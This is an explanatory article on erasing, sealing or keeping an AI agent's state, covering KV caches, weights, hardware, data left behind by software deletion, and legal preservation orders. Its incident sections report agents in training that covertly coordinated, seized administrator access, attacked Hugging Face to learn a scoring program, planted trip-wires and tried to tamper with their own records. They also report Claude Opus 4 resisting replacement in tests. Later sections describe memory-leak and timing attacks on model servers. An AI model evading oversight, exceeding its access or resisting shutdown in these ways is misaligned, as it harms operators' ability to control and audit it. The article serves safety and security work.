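# Erasing an AI agent's memory at the hardware level: methods, failures and proof

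## What an AI agent's state is and where it is stored

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. The program sends the model instructions, runs the tools that the model's output calls for (such as a web browser or code editor), feeds the results back and repeats. While the agent runs, and often long afterwards, the machines involved hold data from which it could resume its work. Erasing an agent's memory at the hardware level means making that data unrecoverable from the chips and drives. Deleting the data in an application usually leaves it readable on the hardware.

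A company may want to erase an agent's memory because it is retiring one that handled customers' secrets, or because it has stopped one that misbehaved and wants to be sure that nobody restarts it. An outside inspector may want evidence that a data centre runs only what its operator has declared. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on erasure experiments at the firm Amodo Design, addresses this last use. Whoever does the erasing first needs to know what the data is, how much of it there is and which hardware holds it.

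*Agent state* means everything that lets an AI agent continue where it left off. It consists of the model's *weights*, the trained numbers that define the model; *working memory*, the data that exists only while the agent runs; and *persistent state*, the data that survives a restart.

### The parts of an agent's state

The weights are the largest part of an agent's state and the least specific to that agent. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) lists 744 billion of them for GLM-5.3, a current open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. A server loads the weights from a file when it starts and only reads them after that. Every agent that runs on GLM-5.3 uses the same weights. Deleting them from a server stops the agent there until somebody downloads them again.

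The rest of the state can differ from one run to the next. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that average about four characters in English. As the model reads a token, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, producing intermediate results called *activations*. In GLM-5.2, the previous version, the list passed between layers has 6,144 numbers, according to the configuration in *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training models with very long inputs. This list takes up about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and other activations soon overwrite it.

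Some of each layer's results stay useful for longer. To produce the next token, the model compares the current position with the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token. The key determines how relevant that token is, and the value carries its content. The server keeps these lists in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them at every step. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the server writes each entry once and reads it at every later step.

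Working memory also includes *prompt buffers*, the areas of ordinary server memory where the agent program assembles the text for each call to the model. They hold the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the last tool's output.

None of this lets an agent remember a session after it ends. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* points out that models on their own keep no record of earlier conversations. An agent's long-term memory comes from the software around the model, which saves information between sessions. The simplest form is a *memory file*, a text note, such as a plan, that the program pastes into the next prompt. A *vector database* does the same job for thousands of notes. It stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the program can search for passages close in meaning to the current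 task.

*Logs* record prompts, outputs and tool calls for debugging or billing. Nobody keeps them to serve as the agent's memory, yet a complete log contains the whole conversation. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot of the agent program's progress, including steps still pending, from which a crashed run can resume. (In model training the same word means a saved copy of the weights.)

Agents that run on the same model share only its weights, so erasing one agent's state differs from *machine unlearning*. Unlearning changes a model's weights to make it behave as if it had never seen particular training data, either by retraining without that data or, with less computation, by further training that pushes the model's behaviour away from it. Erasing one agent's working memory and persistent state does not change the weights.

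*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model designs, uses "contextual memory" for input-dependent information that a model keeps available while it processes a sequence. The term excludes pretrained parameters. Erasing an agent's memory does involve a model's parameters in one case, when an operator has trained a later model on the agent's logs. Wiping the agent's server leaves that model unchanged, so the operator would have to use unlearning or withdraw the model.

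### How large each part is

The size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. GLM-5.3 takes 1,488 GB at 16 bits per weight and 372 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. For the standard kind of KV cache the sum is:

**KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A KV head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Singh applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, an older open-weight model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A session of 128K (131,072) tokens fills 40 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB).

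The text of the same session, at about four bytes per token, takes up half a megabyte, roughly 80,000 times less than the cache. A saved plan takes up a few kilobytes.

Newer models need less cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas looked at seven popular open-weight model families and found that within a year, the newest model in every family but Meta's had moved away from storing plain keys and values for every token. GLM-5.3 stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token and layer in place of separate keys and values, so its cache takes 78 layers × 576 × 2 bytes = 89,856 bytes per token, or about 11 GiB for 128K tokens. An index that the model uses to pick out relevant tokens adds about 3% if each of its numbers takes one byte.

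In other designs, only some layers keep a growing cache. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that three of every four layers in Meta's Muse Glimmer look back no further than 2,048 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K3 instead use *linear attention* in about three quarters of their layers. Each of these layers keeps one fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with every token. The Qwen figures below come from *Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026). The Kimi K3 figures follow *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which assumes the width of the compressed lists because the developer's report does not give it.

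| Model | Layers whose cache grows throughout the session | Bytes per token | Cache at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 of 80 | 327,680 | 40 GiB |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 of 78 | 89,856 | 11 GiB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 65,536 | 8 GiB, plus a fixed-size state |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 24,576 | 3 GiB, plus a fixed-size state |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13 of 52 | 13,312 | 1.7 GiB, including the short-range layers |

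All rows assume 16-bit numbers, though operators often use fewer bits. The size of the fixed-size state in bytes is layers × heads × numbers in each head's block × bytes per number, so it doesn't grow with the number of tokens. For Kimi K3, the same assumptions give about 207 MiB, but Kvedaras and Rasymas list 433 MiB.

The half-megabyte of text matters more than the 40 GiB cache, because a server that still has the text and the weights can rebuild the entire cache by reading the text again, a step called *prefill*. In one test by Kvedaras and Rasymas with a 27-billion-parameter model, the first word of an answer came 6.8 seconds after the model began rereading 32K tokens. Overwriting the cache but leaving the transcript therefore causes only a short delay.

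The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because text can be recovered from a cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas converted one model's cache into the format of another and asked the second model for a fact buried in the conversation. It found the fact 9% of the time. When they also supplied the token at each position, which they worked out from the first layer of the original cache, the rate rose to 99% on texts of 2K to 32K tokens. Text is harder to recover from linear-attention states, because they blend all the tokens together and nobody can expand them into the original sequence.

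A stray copy of working memory that nobody can read can still be enough to continue a session, even on a different model. The same researchers moved whole sessions between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. They copied the fixed-size states with a small correction and converted the rest. The receiving model performed at its normal level apart from a 6% rate of refusals carried over from the first model. In the faster direction, at 64K tokens, it began answering 46.8 times sooner than if it had reread the text.

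### An example server

One example of the hardware involved in an erasure is a compute tray from NVIDIA's GB200 rack, which holds 18 such trays. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the system lists two Grace processors (the CPUs, which run ordinary programs) and four Blackwell GPUs (the accelerators, which run the model) in each tray. A single operating system runs the whole tray, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*.

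Suppose the tray runs one agent that has maintained a company's software for several months. The agent uses GLM-5.3 with 4-bit weights because the 16-bit version would need twice as much accelerator memory as the tray has. Its current session has reached 128K tokens.

| Memory | Technology | Size on the tray | What it holds of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and on-chip caches | SRAM | about 0.5 GB in the GPUs' largest caches, plus smaller stores | numbers in use at this instant |
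| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | DRAM | 744 GB | weights (372 GB), KV cache (11 GiB), activations |
| Server RAM | DRAM | 960 GB | agent program, prompt buffers, overflow from the KV cache |
| Four data SSDs | flash | 15.36 TB | weights file, memory files, vector database, logs, checkpoints |
| Boot SSD | flash | 1.92 TB | operating system and its logs |
| Network cards | mixed | small buffers and some memory of their own | messages in transit |
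| Management controllers | mixed | small | firmware, possibly console records |

The HBM and RAM totals come from Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) and match NVIDIA's own specification. The cache figure is less well supported. It comes from a freeCodeCamp article that gives 126 MB for each GPU. Physical memory can also exceed what software can use. For a tray with the same type of RAM, HPE lists 512 GB soldered to the board, of which 480 GB is usable.

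The agent's own files take up very little of this. If it has logged 200 full sessions at half a megabyte each, and its vector database holds 10,000 notes of about 5 kilobytes each, including their search numbers, then these files and a plan of a few kilobytes total roughly 150 MB, or one part in 100,000 of the data SSDs. The four drives form a RAID 0 array, so the system splits larger files into pieces and spreads them over all four.

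Three technologies hold nearly all of these bits, and they differ in ways that matter for erasure.

*SRAM* uses six transistors per bit. Four of them form a loop of two switches that hold each other in position, so the cell stays at 0 or 1 for as long as it has power. SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of chip area, so designers reserve it for registers and caches.

*DRAM* stores a bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to connect it for reading and writing. The charge leaks, so the memory has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, a process called refresh. HBM is stacked DRAM placed beside the accelerator chip, and the tray's server RAM is low-power DRAM.

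*Flash* traps electrons in an insulated part of a transistor, which changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. The charge normally stays for years without power. A flash drive can write data in small pieces but can erase it only in large blocks.

SRAM and DRAM lose their contents once the power goes, though not always at once, while flash keeps them.

### One request's path through the server

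A developer now messages the agent that the nightly build has failed. The message reaches the tray through one of its six network cards. Two of these are BlueField-3 units, which are themselves small computers and also carry storage and management traffic. The card holds the message in its buffers and copies it into server RAM.

There the agent program puts the prompt together. It reads the plan from the SSDs, searches the vector database for notes on earlier build failures and adds both to the conversation so far. The operating system usually keeps a copy of any recently read file in RAM, so the plan may now be on flash, in that copy and in the prompt buffer. The program converts the text into token numbers and sends them to the GPUs.

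The weights are already in HBM. For each layer, a GPU reads weights and earlier cache entries from HBM through its on-chip caches into registers, where the arithmetic happens. Activations move along the same route in both directions, and the cache entries for new tokens end up in HBM. Since the model is too large for one GPU, activations also travel between the four GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between accelerators. If an operator spread the model over several trays, that traffic would also pass through the rack's NVLink switches, and samdorey counts network switches among the devices whose memory still needs a wiping method.

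Serving software, which runs the model for many requests, typically splits the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens, puts each block wherever there is room in HBM, and keeps a table of which block belongs to which session. According to Singh, this is the default in production systems because it cuts wasted cache memory from 60–80% to under 4%. A single agent's blocks are therefore scattered among those of other sessions, and without the table it is hard to tell which ones to erase.

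Some blocks belong to several sessions. If two agents start from identical instructions, the software can compute the cache for those instructions once and use it for both. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this feature in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Erasing one agent's blocks can therefore remove part of the cache that another agent is using, although the shared part covers only the text that both had in common.

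When HBM runs short, serving software can move blocks of the KV cache to server RAM or an SSD. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a system that stores the cache on disk so that later requests with the same opening can reuse it. The KV cache on such a server is persistent state and can survive a restart that clears HBM. The operating system may also move prompt buffers from RAM to disk when memory is tight.

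Eventually the model produces an instruction to run the failing test. The tokens go back to server RAM, where the agent program turns them into text, writes them to the log and runs the test. The program adds the test's output to the prompt and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the build works. The program then updates the plan file and sends the developer an answer through the network card.

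Finishing a request does not clear the memory it used. Kozyrev and Maiboroda note that serving software can keep the full blocks of a finished request for reuse until it needs the space for something else.

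## Deciding whether to erase, seal or keep the state

People erase agent state for four main purposes, which differ in how much has to go and in who needs proof.

| Goal | What to erase | Who needs convincing |
|---|---|---|
| End a misbehaving agent's run | Its working memory and persistent state, plus anything it left on shared systems | The operator's security staff, and outside investigators after a serious incident |
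| Give an agent a clean start between tasks | KV cache, prompt buffers, memory files and leftovers from the last task | The operator, and the customer whose data the last task involved |
| Retire or destroy a model | Nothing, if the company only retires it; every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and derived models, if it destroys it | The company's management, or a regulator or court that ordered the deletion |
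| Show a rival that no undeclared model or data survives on a cluster | Everything in every machine's memory that the operator has not declared | A rival that trusts neither the operator nor its machines |

An operator can use its own tools to check that an agent starts with no leftover memory. Proving a memory wipe to a rival country requires a special protocol, because the rival has no reason to trust the operator's tools.

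An alternative to erasing a model or its state is *sealing* it, which means keeping it encrypted under restricted access so that the data still exists but nobody runs it.

### What erasing one agent's state achieves

The safety argument for erasing a stopped agent's working memory and persistent state is that they contain its plans, any passwords it has found and its knowledge of the systems around it. A new run without that information has to start over. But the new run loads the same weights, so it has the same dispositions, such as how readily the model cheats or what it does when a task proves impossible.

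Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested this argument by accident. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to otherwise isolated machines. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and switched to a fresh installation the next day. According to a later investigation by the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI attested that the switch erased every message the agents had left there. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by 17:00 UTC on July 8 the agents had a new message board.

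The later agents had also found a new way to write on the board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that they used folder names for their messages, while the earlier agents had put theirs in files. OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board while the old one existed. When the company reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. The wipe removed the messages but not the tendency to write them, which was in the weights.

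This is a weak experiment because the agents' circumstances hardly changed either. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given these tasks still had a reason to cheat and still shared a server. OpenAI also found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during the test could drop more than 100-fold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. An operator who reloads the same weights can therefore reduce the risk by changing the tasks and instructions, which a memory wipe does not change.

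Destroying the weights removes the dispositions, but only if no other copy exists, and nobody can prove that by examining one machine. Even a secret model can survive in earlier checkpoints, in models derived from it, or in part in another model trained on data it generated. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's prototype had generated training data for other models.

### State held outside the agent

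Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 posted its notes as an encoded file, split over several messages. The new agent read them, skipped a check PHASEONE10841 had already made, and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Erasing PHASEONE10841's memory after the handover would not have stopped its research.

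METR describes a similar limit for container resets, which return an agent's isolated environment to an earlier state. A reset rolls back the agent's memory too, but the agent's messages stay on the board. Some agents also left behind working code, setting up "trip-wires" that would send information about the scoring program to the board after the agent had submitted its task and stopped running.

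Other agents could use such leftovers even if they ran on a different model. On July 19, in a separate test, agents based on another internal OpenAI model found encrypted signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. These were in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The agents used them to give themselves administrator access. Their own memory held nothing from an earlier task, but they had not started clean because the leftovers were still in the cache.

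Ending the run therefore involved much more than clearing the agents' servers. On July 20 OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Some state was on other companies' machines because agents had exchanged files through Hugging Face datasets and an outside storage service. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but that figure excludes these outside channels. METR's scans suggest that the outside channels carried only a small minority of the traffic.

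### How OpenAI sealed the prototype

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research prototype, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. In a July 28 update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype "from research access". Fortune (2026) repeated this wording in its report.

The technical report confirms that OpenAI sealed the model rather than erasing it. By July 23 the company had shut down the known workloads using this family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began *rekeying* them (replacing their encryption keys).

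The weights still exist, and whoever controls the keys could run them again. OpenAI gives no method for removing the copies from their original locations. If its staff only deleted the files, the data may still be readable on those drives. Rekeying does not solve this, because an old key still opens any old encrypted copy someone kept.

On July 29, six days after the lockdown and one day after the public statement, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that had been carrying little traffic. If a company can take this long to find a model on its own systems during an emergency, outsiders should be cautious about any early claim that all copies are gone.

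Sealing the prototype limited the investigation. METR could not question the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so METR had to work from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI can still unseal the model for a later study. It can also turn the seal into an erasure by destroying every copy of the key, a method called cryptographic erase, provided that no unencrypted copy remains. Until then, someone could steal the model, or OpenAI could reverse its decision to keep it sealed.

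### Reasons to keep the state

METR's findings depended on records that a thorough wipe would have destroyed. Its investigators saw no board messages from June 26 to July 6, and only one transcript from before the switch to the new server. For that period they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline, so the records METR didn't see may still exist.

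At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts clearly wanted to tamper with their records, because they believed that the scoring program would read them. Some tried to trigger a container reset, which would have removed recent activity from the transcript. METR found no sign that they succeeded by July 13. An agent that can trigger an erase function could use it to destroy evidence, so operators should keep the controls out of the agent's reach.

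The usual way to preserve evidence is to copy the records before wiping the machine, and this works. But a full transcript and the weights are enough to resume the session, so the copy should be sealed and preferably stored apart from the weights.

**Legal duties.** The law may require a company to keep data that it wants to erase or that users have asked it to erase. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say it would do so without an order. On May 13 the judge ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang,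 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. The district judge left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

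The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers listed.

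Such an order limits what an operator may erase, but it doesn't rule out erasing a server. This one covered output logs, which are one part of persistent state, but not KV caches or weights. An operator in OpenAI's position could move the logs to separate storage and wipe the rest. The order disadvantaged users who had deleted their chats, because OpenAI kept the text anyway.

Nobody can restore a model after destroying the last copy of its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The stated aim is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Under this policy, Anthropic keeps a model's weights after taking it out of service. Claude Opus 3,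 retired on January 5, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving the weights of old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from them. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Promising to preserve the weights could make retirement less threatening to such a model, although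 Anthropic presents no test showing that the promise changes behaviour.

Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights does not cover the memory files or logs of individual agents, so the company can erase those without breaking it. The commitment also has no exception for a model that proves dangerous. Anthropic could seal such a model, but would then have to guard the weights for as long as the company exists. The commitment may not apply to a short-lived experimental model with little internal use.

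For an agent that has misbehaved, these considerations favour stopping the run, copying the records to sealed storage and erasing the working state. If the model itself seems to be at fault, they also favour sealing the weights. Destroying the weights makes more sense when the law requires it, or when the danger of theft or reuse outweighs what people could still learn from them.

### Orders to delete models

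The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithm derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes a later settlement that extended the remedy to children's data held by Kurbo by WW.

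The 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, shows what compliance involves. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to "delete or destroy" all models and algorithms it had developed, wholly or partly, with biometric data from the app's users. As proof, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, and interview people at the company.

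The order let Everalbum keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, but the company had to describe what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days after the duty to preserve ended, it had to swear that it had deleted the remaining material.

The order does not define deletion, name a sanitisation standard or require anyone to examine a drive. A company could delete the model files, honestly swear that it had done so, and still leave recoverable data behind. It could also keep a copy and lie about it, at the risk of prosecution. That risk makes a sworn statement somewhat credible to a regulator that can question staff and seek penalties, but much less credible to a foreign rival that can do neither.

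Regulators still receive this kind of proof. On April 7, 2026, the facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos of OkCupid users and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, so copies had nearly twelve years to spread. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Its settlement was with OkCupid and its parent company, and bans them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

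### Proposals for safety functions in hardware

Some proposals would move safety controls from software into hardware. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for this at the AI Infra Summit in California in September 2025. He argued that software safeguards rest on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that people can still switch it off. Press reports of the talk mention kill switches for AI clusters, on-chip monitoring for abnormal behaviour and protected areas for running code, but not memory erasure.

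Two U.S. representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems.

Stopping a machine and erasing it are separate operations, and a switch that cut the power would leave everything on the SSDs in place.

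## Why deleting in software leaves data behind

Suppose the operator of the example tray starts erasing the maintenance agent with the ordinary commands. They end the session, delete the plan file and the logs, and remove the container in which the agent program ran. The data no longer appears in any file listing, and a new session starts without it, but most of the bytes are still on the chips and drives. Each command changed an entry in a table that records which space is in use, and the old contents stay until something else needs the space. Systems work this way because changing a table entry takes almost no time, while overwriting takes longer the more data there is.

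### What each command changes

After the agent program sends a prompt to the model, it frees the buffer that held the text. The *allocator*, the code that manages the program's memory, adds the buffer to a list of free space and usually keeps it for the program's next request for memory. Adding the buffer to the list changes a few bytes at most. The prompt remains until the program writes something else there, and a shorter text overwrites only part of it.

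When the program exits, the operating system takes back its memory without clearing it. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) describes the existing safeguard, which returns zeros to a process that reads memory it has not yet written. Linux normally clears the memory when it assigns it to the next process, so on a tray with 960 GB of RAM, an old prompt may remain there for a long time.

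A directory links a file's name to a record, which lists the blocks on the drive that hold the file's contents. The delete command removes the name. The file system marks the record and blocks as free only once the file has no other name and no running program has it open. A deleted log therefore survives in full while any program still has it open. Overwriting a file before deleting it may not erase the original data on an SSD, because the drive writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old version in stale flash pages.

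The serving software counts how many sessions use each block of the KV cache. Ending a session lowers the count for its blocks, and a block whose count reaches zero goes on the free list. Its keys and values stay in HBM for possible reuse, and an outsider can sometimes detect that reuse. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026), a study of software for running models on personal computers, measured how long a server took to begin its answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, it took 47 milliseconds if the cache already held the prompt's opening and 1,150 milliseconds if it did not. The two sets of times did not overlap for any of the four models tested, even over a real internet connection. A client can therefore check a guess about how someone else's prompt began by timing the server, without reading any memory.

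A container combines read-only files from a template with a writable layer that holds the agent's changes. Removing the container deletes the writable layer, which amounts to many ordinary file deletions. It usually doesn't delete *volumes*, which are storage areas that operators attach so that data will outlast the container. Volumes are therefore a natural place for an agent's memory files and vector database.

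### Copies that nobody asked for

An operator can delete only the copies they know about, and the operating system makes others. It may move some of a program's memory to an area of the disk called *swap*, where the data can remain even after it has been loaded back into RAM. When a program fails, the system may save the program's memory to a file called a crash dump for developers to study. This file can contain the conversation, the tool outputs and any passwords the agent was using. Debugging software can write similar dumps of GPU memory.

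A snapshot preserves a file system as it was at one moment, so deleting a file afterwards removes it from the current view but does not free its blocks. Backups put more copies on other machines. Many databases also write each change to a separate log before they update the main file, and a deleted row can survive in that log.

Application settings also affect whether prompts are left in files. Ibrahim and his co-authors put a random marker in each test prompt and searched the files of two popular desktop programs, LM Studio and Ollama. In the tested installation, LM Studio's default configuration wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where the markers were still readable days later. After the researchers switched off the "logSensitiveData" setting and restarted LM Studio, they repeated the test and found no markers. They found no prompts in Ollama's files.

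Some servers, including the widely used llama.cpp, can save a whole session on request so that a user can resume it later. The llama.cpp server did not check who owned the saved session. In all 200 trials, a second client with its own valid key restored the first client's session, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the first client's secret. Someone erasing an agent therefore has to find its saved sessions too.

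### Leftover prompts in server memory

Ibrahim and colleagues also counted the copies that a prompt leaves in RAM. They ran four open-weight models on llama.cpp, captured the server process's memory after each answer and searched it for that prompt's marker. In three runs, every prompt they measured left 13 or 14 readable copies. They then had twelve users send prompts one after another to the same server process. At the end, they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB.

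Tracing the server with a debugger showed where the copies came from. The server receives a request as structured text, parses it, inserts the prompt into the model's chat template, and prepares the result for conversion into tokens. Several of these steps copy the text. Some copy it more than once, because the program moves text that outgrows its buffer to a larger one and frees the old buffer without erasing it. The allocator then keeps the freed buffers for reuse.

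Moving part of Qwen3.5-9B's computation to a GPU did not prevent this. The researchers found nine marker matches in ordinary RAM after one request, though not necessarily from nine different prompts, and sixteen after two more requests. In a separate check, the original nine were still there after ten idle seconds. The text has to pass through server RAM before it reaches the GPU, so the same preparation steps leave the same kind of residue. The test did not cover models that run entirely on a GPU.

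The researchers then modified the server to overwrite, after use, the KV cache and selected buffers that held prompts, and repeated the twelve-user test.

| | Original server | With clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 (29% fewer) |
| Recovered plain text | about 10.8 MB | about 3.35 MB (69% less) |
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The last row matters most for erasure. Clearing worked where it was applied, and all 56 inspected cache cells were clean. But each affected user still had about seven copies on average in buffers that the modification did not reach, and one copy is enough to read the prompt. The hard part was finding every buffer that had held the text. Clearing the KV cache had little effect on speed, changing the average response time by less than 0.6% for every model, over 50 requests each.

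Ending the server process avoids much of that search. After shutting down the server, the researchers found no markers in the memory regions that had belonged to it. They note that this shows only that the process no longer had access to the physical memory, not that anything had overwritten it. An operator can therefore shut down the server first and then clear all of the machine's RAM.

The tests ran on a machine with 16 GB of RAM, and the example tray would probably use different serving software, so the exact counts will not apply to it. The same causes probably will, because any server that accepts text requests has to parse them, fill in a template and produce tokens.

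### Data left in GPU memory

The safeguard that stops a program from reading data left in memory by the previous one did not originally cover GPUs, which manage their own memory. Zhou and his co-authors exploited this with a program that needed no special privileges. It filled the GPU's memory with a fixed value, waited for another application to release some memory, then read whatever had changed.

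Recovering pictures from the raw bytes took more work, because GPU memory does not record an image's width or where it begins. The researchers relied on the similarity between neighbouring rows of an image, which makes the data repeat roughly once per row. They recovered parts of the address bar and of web pages from Google Chrome, including an account name and email titles. They also recovered fragments of a document's text from Adobe Reader, and found that GIMP and Matlab leaked data. The attack also worked between virtual machines, because the GPU stayed powered while one customer's machine shut down and another's started.

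Eight years later, in *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used a similar fault to eavesdrop on a language model. Data leaked from *local memory*, a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units. In their test, a short "writer" program filled local memory with a known number, and a short "listener" program started afterwards and looked for it.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the listener could collect about 5.5 MB, the card's entire local memory (84 units of 64 KiB). This added up to 181 MB over one query to a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker first worked out which open-weight model the victim was using, then captured the inputs to its last layer, which were small enough to fit in local memory. Computing that layer's output from these inputs gave the attacker the victim's answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reproduced the attack on a Xiaomi 12 phone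 in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*. They describe feeding stolen KV pairs back into the same model to reconstruct the conversation.

The position of the manufacturers on February 1, 2024, according to Sorensen and Khlaaf, was as follows:

| Manufacturer | Status |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable in January |
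| AMD | Still vulnerable; the company was looking into mitigations |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Both confirmed that their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No reply; two GPUs passed the test |

An operator with older hardware can run the writer and listener to check whether a later update has fixed the fault on a particular machine. Sorensen and Khlaaf also suggest a software fix in which every GPU program overwrites its local memory with zeros before it ends. The programmer has to stop the compiler from deleting this step, because a compiler may remove code that writes values nothing reads.

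NVIDIA's answer is reassuring for anyone who shares the example tray with other users, but it is about what one program can read of another's data and does not establish when the old bytes leave the chip.

### Deleted records in agent memory

Deleting a record from an agent's long-term memory also leaves data behind, whatever the allocator or file system, because the software around the model summarises old conversations, writes notes based on earlier notes and computes search vectors (embeddings) from all of them. Even if an operator physically overwrites the original record, these derived records still hold some of its information.

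*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could still reveal information after the record containing it was deleted. The researchers used pairs of agents with the same memory, except that one had received a secret code. The software summarised each agent's records, and the researchers then deleted the record containing the code. When asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in about two thirds of cases where the agent had received it, and in none where it had not.

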